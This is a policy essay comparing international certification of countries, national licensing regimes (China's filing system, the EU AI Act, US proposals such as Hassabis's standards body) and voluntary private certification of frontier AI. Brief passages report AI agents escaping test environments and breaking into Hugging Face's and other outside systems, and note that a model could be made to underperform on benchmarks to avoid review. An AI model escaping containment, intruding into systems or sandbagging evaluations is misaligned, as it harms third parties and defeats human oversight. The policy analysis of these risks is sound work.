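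But the developer may have trained the small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the small distilled models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how capabilities can spread beyond the original developer. If the larger model came from an uncertified country, customs would have to trace the phone's model back to it. The proposal does not specify whether the ban covers models distilled from those of uncertified countries.

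Trager and colleagues include a much broader version of the rule in their list of what states would do. Its import standards would require "any AI involved in product development" to have been trained in a certified country. Read literally, this would bar a phone with no AI in it if an engineer had used a chatbot trained in an uncertified country to design the circuit board. Customs could not enforce that. A rule covering only frontier models that a product contains or connects to would be much more practical.

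The easiest way to enforce even the narrow rule would be to make importers prove that they comply. A certified country's regulator could give each licensed model a number, and the phone maker would declare the numbers. Customs would refuse phones without them and send a few of the rest to a laboratory. Trager and colleagues cite timber as a precedent, since auditors follow certified wood from owner to owner. They note that digital files can be marked, but admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. A large phone maker would probably declare honestly because it has a lot to lose. But a small app maker could send its users' requests to an uncertified model abroad, and customs would have no goods to stop. The proposed rule covers sales as well as imports, so a regulator could act against the app, but the regulator would first have to find out which model the app used.

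The member might also have to defend the ban at the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law allows restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, provided they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. This test should favour a ban on a model that helps people make biological weapons, but not a ban on a phone because it has a model that sorts photos, since the member could test the model instead. Suspicion of protectionism would also be reasonable, since Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, finds that nationalist AI policies appear to help the countries with the largest and most established technology firms.

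### Sovereignty, caseload and local enforcement

Certifying countries intrudes less on sovereignty than a global licence would. A parliament could choose how to meet the minimum standards, and no foreign official would have to enter a developer's offices. A small country that depends on selling to members would have less freedom, since it would have to adopt standards that larger countries had probably shaped. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the board, but would also reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI.

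Certifying countries could give the IAIO more cases than certifying companies would. By Heim's estimate, a global authority that certified companies would have about 30 applicants, whereas an IAIO with as many members as ICAO would have to audit more than 190 countries. Many of those audits would be short because the country has no frontier developer. Certifying countries saves work when the rules also cover data centres, smaller developers or companies that deploy AI, because national regulators would handle those thousands of cases.

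Local enforcement is the proposal's clearest advantage. A national regulator can fine a company, search its premises and take away its licence under laws that the country's courts already apply. This closes the legal gap in the designs for a global authority.

Certifying countries also makes each developer's access to foreign customers depend on its government. If the IAIO refused a country a certificate, careful developers there would lose their foreign customers just as careless ones would, and they could not earn certificates themselves. They could lobby for better regulation, which is part of the proposal's purpose, or move to another country. Because the penalty would be so large, the IAIO would also be reluctant to impose it on a country with many important developers.

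### Regulators that only look strict

The firewall that keeps a developer's secrets from the IAIO would also hide a regulator's failures. A government that wants to be certified and to keep its AI industry could pass a strong law and then enforce it weakly. A captured regulator, one that serves the companies it is supposed to oversee, might do this without the government telling it to. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists the usual ways companies capture regulators, which are lobbying, hiring former regulators and influencing the wording of the rules.

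Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO would examine enforcement as well as the text of the law, and would probably check whether the regulatory system achieves defined outcomes. Good outcomes are hard to choose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' AI oversight, shows the difficulty. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, a country reaches the third-highest tier by having policies specific to agents, and the second-highest by also setting requirements on permissions or oversight and taking regulatory action. These criteria are sensible for comparing countries, but a regulator could meet them by fining a few small companies and leaving the largest alone.

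The proposal also offers monitoring by the IAIO itself. It cites Hans Blix, who compared the IAEA's inspections to a lift company's when he was head of the agency, since people might not trust a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift. But the proposal predicts that the countries with the most advanced developers will do their own inspections, so the developers that most need an outside inspector would not have one.

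The IAIO could partly test a regulator without seeing any company's secrets by giving the regulator a deliberately flawed model and checking whether it finds the flaws. This would measure the regulator's competence, but not its willingness to confront a national champion.

Several of the same researchers later studied the harder problem of checking compliance without revealing secrets. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative write that countries might refuse to regulate their companies unless they can see that their rivals are doing the same. The resulting report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), concludes that nobody could verify compliance with international rules on data-centre computing if the rules took effect immediately, but that it should be possible after about five years of serious effort.

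Under the scheme, equipment in the developer's data centre would record what the chips do as cryptographic commitments, which work like fingerprints that identify data without revealing it. The developer would later send the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Computers there would check the data against the commitments, run the agreed tests, report the results and delete the data. Foreign inspectors would learn whether the developer had followed the rules, but not how it had built its model.

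This would let the IAIO check a regulator's findings without breaching the firewall, which makes it the most important improvement on the 2023 design. But Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that fully does this, and the method alone cannot verify computations in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. They also assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, the 1,000-chip threshold in the 2023 sketch would miss too much.

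### The military exemption

The definition of civilian AI depends on who builds a system and for what purpose. A model that a company trains on its own initiative and later sells to an army seems to fall under the IAIO's rules, but the same model doesn't if the defence ministry commissions it before training starts. A government could therefore take a project out of the scheme by signing a contract early enough. A draft of the EU's AI Act had a similar problem. ECNL (2022) found it unclear whether the draft's military exemption covered systems that companies developed without a government order but meant to sell only to armed forces.

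Shared data centres make this worse, because one may train a civilian model on some of its chips and a military model on the rest. Inspectors would have to confirm that the secret part really was military without looking inside it. Trager and colleagues propose starting with civilian AI, because companies are in the lead, and pursuing military agreements in parallel. That order is reasonable, but the military exemption would be difficult to end later. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of effort.

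### If the leading countries stay out

Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have regulators for the IAIO to assess. In July 2026 the United States was still designing one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The likely model was FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban American AI or abandon their own rule. Withholding chips would be a weak threat against the country whose companies design most of the best ones. A ban would also cut off services that members' own businesses use. Other countries experienced a similar loss in 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Brookings, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models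 scorches its hopes*). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that June because of the government. The episode gives other countries a reason to want a say in the rules, but it also shows how much control the United States already has without joining the system.

Trager and colleagues would offer the leading countries reserved board seats, a large market with consistent rules, and the freedom to run their own extra checks on other countries. If that isn't enough, a club of friendly countries could start alone. Its members would trust one another with more secrets, but outsiders would be less likely to accept its standards. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests that a shared baseline among the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction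 would do much to deter companies from moving to laxer countries. A club without the United States would fall well short of that.

The United States has tried something like the export half of the scheme on its own. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and banned exports of advanced chips to the lowest tier, which included China and Russia. It also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful models but exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage in deals with other countries. An IAIO certificate would interfere with the last two aims because, under strong enforcement, the United States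 would have to refuse chips to an uncertified ally even if it wanted the sale or had promised the chips in a deal.

A less ambitious version would drop the automatic trade bans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that countries could agree on common domestic rules, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and review one another's compliance as FATF members do, without a formal treaty. Governments would find this easier to accept, but a country that failed its review would lose little unless others chose to act on the result.

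## The case for national licensing

A global authority and a system of certified countries would both rely on national governments to enforce their decisions. Supporters of national licensing want those governments to make the decisions too. Each country would choose which developers, models or activities need a license, and would grant or refuse licenses under its own law.

Governments already have the powers that an international body would have to borrow, such as searching offices and imprisoning a company's managers. They can also act quickly. In the summer of 2026, American officials improvised restrictions twice, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An international body would have had to persuade the US government to impose them.

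Voters can remove a government whose licensing is too strict or too lax, whereas the staff of a global authority would answer to a board of states. But voters can remove only their own government. If a Kenyan hospital loses its records to an attacker using an American model, Kenyans cannot vote out the US government over its licensing.

National licensing also keeps secrets within the country. A country's own examiners can use classified knowledge about weapons, and developers do not have to show their methods to staff from rival states. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that any body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

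Finally, nobody yet knows which rules work. If 20 countries try different ones, a bad rule harms only the country that adopted it, and other countries can copy a good one. This approach works only if governments publish what they do and the harm from a failed rule stays in the country that tried it. If a lax rule let a dangerous model out, the harm would reach every other country too.

### China: approval before launch

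China comes closest to licensing AI in the ordinary sense. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must file the service with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. Companies that use a model only internally or for research are exempt.

The company assesses the service's security, or pays someone else to do it, and submits the results to the provincial internet regulator. The regulator reviews them and passes the case to the national Cyberspace Administration. This is officially a filing, but it is effectively an approval because the company must complete it before launch.

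China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 specification. The specification lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covering discrimination and breaches of privacy. The assessor asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. These pass marks suit a regulator worried about offensive or politically unwelcome text. They would be far too low for instructions on making a biological weapon, because one bad answer could be enough to help someone make one.

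A developer that builds an app on someone else's filed model has the lighter duty of registering with the local regulator. Every app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Customs officers would need roughly the same numbering scheme to check the phone in the previous section, but it works here because one government issues all the numbers.

In China, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services had grown by 497 in ten months, from the 748 reported for the end of 2025 in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator is also completing filings faster. It completed 48 in January and February, according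 to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and 133 in September and October.

So one country can process far more applicants than the 30 or so frontier developers that a global authority might have to certify. But the figures count only the services that got through. They leave out services that failed and companies that ignore the rules, and they don't measure how carefully anyone checked the services. In the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of filed and registered services, though many of the products may have broken rules unrelated to filing.

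### The European Union: mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act works more like product-safety rules for kettles than like a licence. It lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and also covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and document all of this.

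Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. A company that supplies loan-screening software to a bank would therefore assess its own product. Some systems need a notified body, an outside organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to do these assessments. If a medical device already needs a notified body, the same body also assesses its AI. Providers of biometric identification systems need a notified body unless they fully apply the official European standards.

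A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for products. A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment, unless it described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. None of the designs for a global authority includes a similar exemption. The exemption suits a hiring system that retrains every month on new data, but it is less useful for a frontier model, whose developer often cannot predict what the next version will be able to do.

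Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the proposals above. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

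None of these developers needs the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, examine the model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

The high-risk rules were due to apply at the same time, but the standards providers need to assess themselves were late. The revised timetable postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A government can pass a law much faster than engineers can agree on what compliance means, and a global authority would have the same problem with more governments involved.

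### The plan for an American standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body for the United States on 14 July 2026. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. FINRA examines brokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

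Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks that the body would choose and regularly update. This avoids a weakness of computing thresholds, which miss a model once someone finds a way to train it with less computing power. But a developer cannot be sure whether its model counts until after training, and one that wanted to escape review could make its model do badly on the benchmarks. Hassabis expects frontier status to bring prestige, which would make that less tempting.

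Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tries to get around its safeguards, and whether it deceives people. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The rule would cover foreign and open-weight models, so the Toronto developer would have to apply too. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

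In its compulsory phase this would be a licence, even if it were called something else. Hassabis leaves out some of the most important details. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply with the voluntary version by sharing its model two days before launch. He also doesn't say what happens if the examiners need longer than 30 days. If the developer may release the model anyway, it has a reason to answer questions slowly, and if it has to wait, the 30 days are only an estimate.

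The legal basis is also missing. FINRA has power over brokers because Congress made it illegal for most of them to trade with the public without belonging to such a body. A president could set up a voluntary body for AI, but would probably need Congress to make membership compulsory.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised the plan, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested something similar a month earlier, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aviation. Companies rarely welcome a regulator this warmly, and these may have done so partly because they already faced unpredictable restrictions.

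### What FINRA did not have to deal with

Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations published the most careful critique of the plan. The critique's writers include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They consider the FINRA model reasonable but think its success depends on the answers to five questions that Hassabis left open.

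One concern is whether a certification authority can stay independent of the industry it certifies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and this conflict of interest damaged public trust in the ratings. FINRA guards against such conflicts by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives. But the public representatives may develop conflicts of their own over time, which can shift the board's priorities.

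FINRA's examiners have also never made a finding that was itself a national security secret. An AI examiner soon would, for instance by finding that a model can break into a type of power-station controller. If the intelligence agencies controlled such findings, the examining body could become their subsidiary without their usual protections. If it avoided secret matters, it might leave dangerous capabilities untested, and the United States could learn about them from an enemy.

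According to the critique, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would also probably not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The American public might not trust the body either if it tested for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

Access is a more immediate problem. Developers currently decide, for each release, what outside evaluators may see, and bind them with non-disclosure agreements. Even an honest evaluator that depends on this access can miss what the developer withholds. Most of the few people able to do this work are also employed by the developers. The last question, measurement, affects every kind of certifier because there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

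The proposed remedy for the conflict of interest is to have companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. This is a good rule, and much better than asking examiners to ignore who pays them, but someone else would have to fund that work. If the government does, the body becomes more independent of the companies but loses some independence from the president.

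### What Washington did instead

The White House had begun reviewing models before Hassabis published his plan. In early June, President Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews, after cancelling an earlier signing because of the text. He said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026).

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA, a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Silicon Valley's complaints about the summer's improvised restrictions were part of the background, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order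 for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

The voluntary reviews went ahead in private. On 4 August the White House showed the leading companies its draft framework for vetting models, which it did not plan to publish. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that might take part would know the details. Secrecy makes the tests harder to cheat, but it also prevents other countries from copying rules that work, which removes one of the main benefits of national experiments.

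In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*). It mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start".

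Trump's worry about losing the lead is a weaker objection to a release review than to a limit on training. A developer can keep working on its next model while examiners test the current one. The developer would lose a few weeks of sales and customer feedback, which matters to the company but would hardly determine which country leads.

Congress has not filled the gap. The FRONTIER Act, one of the stricter proposals, would allow penalties on developers of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders against a frontier developer when catastrophe was imminent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, though Trump will still be able to veto bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control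 could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

The states have gone further than the federal government, but none of the three leading state laws requires a licence. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Both require developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits are not required until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, no American government requires a developer to get permission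 before releasing a frontier model.

### Bengio's case for a licence

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to require licences for frontier AI at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting, where Altman and Amodei also spoke.

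Bengio said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. The companies also say that competition prevents them from slowing down. Bengio replied that the race "is the product of choices", and that they could choose differently. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and that developers should have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable. Drug companies have to show this before they sell a medicine, but under the accord and the state laws, an AI developer may go ahead unless someone has grounds to stop it.

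Bengio is right that companies could slow down, but any company that did so alone would lose business to the others. A licence solves this for companies under the same government by holding them all back at once, but it doesn't restrain rivals abroad.

The incidents Bengio cited expose a gap in the Hassabis plan. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during similar tests. The Hassabis plan would give reviewers a model up to 30 days before release, which may be too late to prevent accidents while the developer is still testing it. China's filing rules also leave out systems that the public cannot use, and the AI Act largely exempts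 testing and development before a product goes on the market. A licence to develop the most capable models, with conditions on how to contain them during testing, would cover this stage.

Such a licence would be harder to design because the examiner would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, as the global authority would with the Toronto company's plans. And if no developer can prove that its model will be safe, the regulator would have to either refuse everyone, which amounts to a ban, or accept weaker proof. Bengio's proposal therefore depends heavily on how much proof a government demands, and people who agree about licensing may disagree completely about that.

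### Leakage abroad

One objection to a national licence is that it applies in only one country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why China would pay any attention to an American standards body. Under the Hassabis plan, a Chinese developer would need approval to sell in the United States, but not elsewhere. If it published a model's parameters, Americans could download them, and so could criminals who want to attack American computers.

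Supporters can reply that a licence does the most good where the most capable developers are. The summer's break-ins involved OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, so the United States could have set conditions on those tests without asking any other country. This reply is strong while a few American companies lead, but it weakens as others catch up. It also doesn't help a country without frontier developers, which can regulate what companies sell there but not what they build elsewhere.

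### Twenty approvals for one model

Separate national reviews repeat the same audits and may also delay developers. Suppose the Toronto developer applies in 20 countries at once, and each country independently has a 90% chance of finishing its review within 30 days. The chance that all 20 finish within 30 days is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so a company that wants to launch everywhere on the same day would usually have to wait longer.

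A developer could launch country by country, as drug companies do, but small countries would often come last. Mutual recognition of test results would remove most of the repeated work, and each government could still make the final decision. American states have made compliance easier with a simpler method, copying one another's laws. Their three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This gives developers one set of rules to learn, but they may still have to prove to each government that they follow them.

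### An advantage for incumbents

A licence with a fixed cost burdens small companies most. If approval cost $5 million, it would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a company earning $50 billion and 10% from one earning $50 million. Hassabis would address this by exempting every model below the frontier, so most start-ups would never have to apply. A company that could afford to train a frontier model could probably afford the review.

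The exemption does not help a new company that reaches the frontier cheaply, and it leaves the established companies with a head start in shaping the tests. They would help write the first tests, supply most of the money and employ most of the experts. The secret White House framework shows how this can happen even without a licence. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the framework. A company that has seen the draft can build its next model to suit it, while the others have to guess. Publishing the rules, but not the test questions, would remove much of that advantage without weakening security much.

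### Licences and politics

A government that can refuse licences can use that power to punish companies it dislikes or to control what people read. China openly uses its system to control what people read, since political content is part of the test.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks any American agency would face the same temptation. He writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. An official who refused to license a company the president favoured, or insisted on licensing one the president disliked, could lose their job the same day. A self-regulatory body would be one step further from the White House, but a federal official would still supervise it. Gadinis would have an independent standards board write the rules and outside auditors check that developers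 follow them.

Published criteria, fixed deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make favouritism harder, but they would not stop a president from choosing examiners who shared the president's views. Politics has influenced decisions even without a licensing law. In the summer of 2026 the government restricted two companies' models, and the companies had no published rules to cite in their defence. A licensing law would at least give a judge rules to apply. An international authority would have the advantage of being harder for one president to control, but the largest countries would probably compete to control it.

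### How far one market's rules can spread

National licensing would not need a global authority if one large country's rules spread to the rest. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 because EU rules influence products sold far outside the EU. A company must follow a large market's rules to sell there, and it may follow them everywhere if making separate versions is expensive. Other governments may then copy the law, sometimes because their own companies already comply.

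A company follows a strict market's rule worldwide when keeping a separate version for that market would cost more than following the rule everywhere else. Once a developer has written a safety framework for California or a technical file for the EU, using it elsewhere costs almost nothing. The same is usually true of fixes to a model. If American examiners find that a model helps people attack hospitals, and the developer retrains it, the developer has little reason to keep selling the old version abroad.

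A delay is different because it could lead the developer to launch abroad first, unless the law also restricted foreign sales. If a model would earn $10 million a day outside the United States, waiting 30 days for the American review would cost $300 million, while blocking American users for that month would cost very little. Launching abroad first would let people in other countries use the model before the examiners had finished reviewing it. Hassabis's compulsory phase covers deployment in the US market, so the American government would need broader rules to protect people elsewhere.

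Companies have already kept products out of markets with strict rules. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that handles both images and text, and Apple delayed its AI features there. Both blamed European regulation, though neither was objecting mainly to the AI Act. Companies can do this easily because they can switch software features off by country.

There is better evidence of rules spreading within the United States. Crowell &amp; Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* finds that the three state laws have "effectively created a national compliance standard". OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". But the states share a language, a market and a legal tradition. The rules that have spread so far also mostly require publishing documents and reporting incidents, and *c* is small for such rules.

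There is less evidence that a jurisdiction's rules change what companies do outside it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that American companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signing is a convenient way to show compliance in Europe, so it doesn't prove that the companies follow the code anywhere else. Apple has filed its AI service in China and extended the filing to tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), but a company can follow Chinese content rules in China without applying them elsewhere.

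Gadinis argues that the EU copied its regime almost intact from what companies were already doing. That fits the duties on general-purpose models, which resemble the leading developers' own testing and reporting. It fits the high-risk rules much less well, since their declarations, notified bodies and CE marks come from European product law. Gadinis's example of accounting is more persuasive. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use accounting standards written by an independent board in London, and the United States, which never adopted them, has a similar board of its own. This system developed without a treaty, though it took decades.

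Market rules apply only to companies that want to sell something. A government can't use them to regulate a developer that keeps its best model for its own use, or one that gives away its model's parameters and has no business in the country.

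## The case for voluntary standards and private certification

Supporters of voluntary certification want AI standards to develop as accounting standards did, with private experts going first and governments following. Without waiting for a law or treaty, people who build and test AI would write down good practice, private certifiers would check who follows it, and customers would favour the companies that pass.

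### Speed, borders and buyers

Practitioners can change a test faster than a legislature can change a law. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI laws are slow to pass because they need consultation and approval. If a new trick for getting round a model's safeguards spreads this week, evaluators can add it to their tests next week. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity risks without a "race to the bottom". Both companies would also prefer to write the rules themselves.

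The argument from speed favours small groups of specialists over the formal standards bodies, which are much slower. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, and late standards delayed the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act.

Private standards also work easily across borders. In 2006 five payment-card companies set up a council to maintain security rules for everyone who handles card data. Shops in Lagos and Lisbon follow the same rules because their contracts require it, and no agreement between governments was needed. Large buyers of AI could do something similar. If a health ministry bought only from certified suppliers, foreign software companies would have a reason to get certified.

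Insurers could add to the pressure to get certified by charging uncertified companies more. Fire insurers did much to establish electrical safety testing in the United States in the 1890s, but they had data from many fires. Insurers have no comparable record for pricing the risk of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

The freedom to write standards also produces a great many of them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. A global authority would remove that confusion, but also the chance to find out which standard works best.

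### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard covers management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work.

Suppose a bank that screens loan applications with AI wants the certificate. It must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose how to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and event logs, and the bank must justify any it leaves out. It then audits itself, and senior managers review the results. An outside certifier reads the documents and later visits to check whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

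The auditor confirms that the bank has a management system and follows it, but does not test whether the model treats applicants fairly. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and each bank chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified banks could examine the same model and make opposite decisions. The certificate may also cover only part of the bank.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In 2026 it reported the four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests. The certificate had never covered whether the models would stay inside their test environments, so these cases don't make it false, but a customer who took it as proof of a safe model would have misread it.

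ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which already require impartiality and forbid certifiers to consult on the systems they audit. The new standard adds that the audit team must understand AI and its typical risks, and that the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. This should improve audits of the management system, but those audits still do not evaluate the model itself.

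Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their services. All of them sell to businesses whose purchasing departments ask for such certificates. The total number of certificates is a small fraction of the number for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which had more than a million valid certificates at the end of 2022.

Malta's voluntary scheme for certifying AI systems still had no applicants in 2021, which shows that such a scheme can go unused when buyers don't ask for certification. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which ran the scheme, has since become one of the bodies that enforce the EU's mandatory AI Act in Malta.

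### A legal reward for volunteering

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, wants to create the demand for certification that Malta lacked. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits.

A legislature first sets up a government commission to license private certifiers. The commission checks that each certifier is technically competent and independent of the industry. It should license several so that they compete. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them. The certifier publishes standards for safety and security, checks the developer against them, and audits it once a year. It certifies the company rather than a particular model, because developers now update their models almost weekly. Under this system, the Toronto developer would not have faced the question of whether an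 updated model is a new product.

In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. (A tort is a wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the victim can sue.) If a fraudster uses the model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner can sue the fraudster but not the developer.

The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws it. It also remains liable for what its models do when it uses them itself, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would also continue to apply.

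Ball's proposal addresses the objection that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. If a certifier ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection, including the careful ones. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

An example with invented numbers shows when the threat of losing protection would drive clients away from a lax certifier. Suppose the certifier saves each client $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost a client $500 million. The saving is worth the risk as long as the yearly chance of losing protection is below 20/500, or 4%. Suppose also that each client has a 1% chance each year of causing a harm so serious that the commission revokes the certifier's licence, which ends protection for all its clients. With five clients, the chance of revocation is 1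 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, so each would do better to leave. With four, it is 3.9%, and each would do better to stay. The threat may therefore fail with frontier developers, because there are only a few of them.

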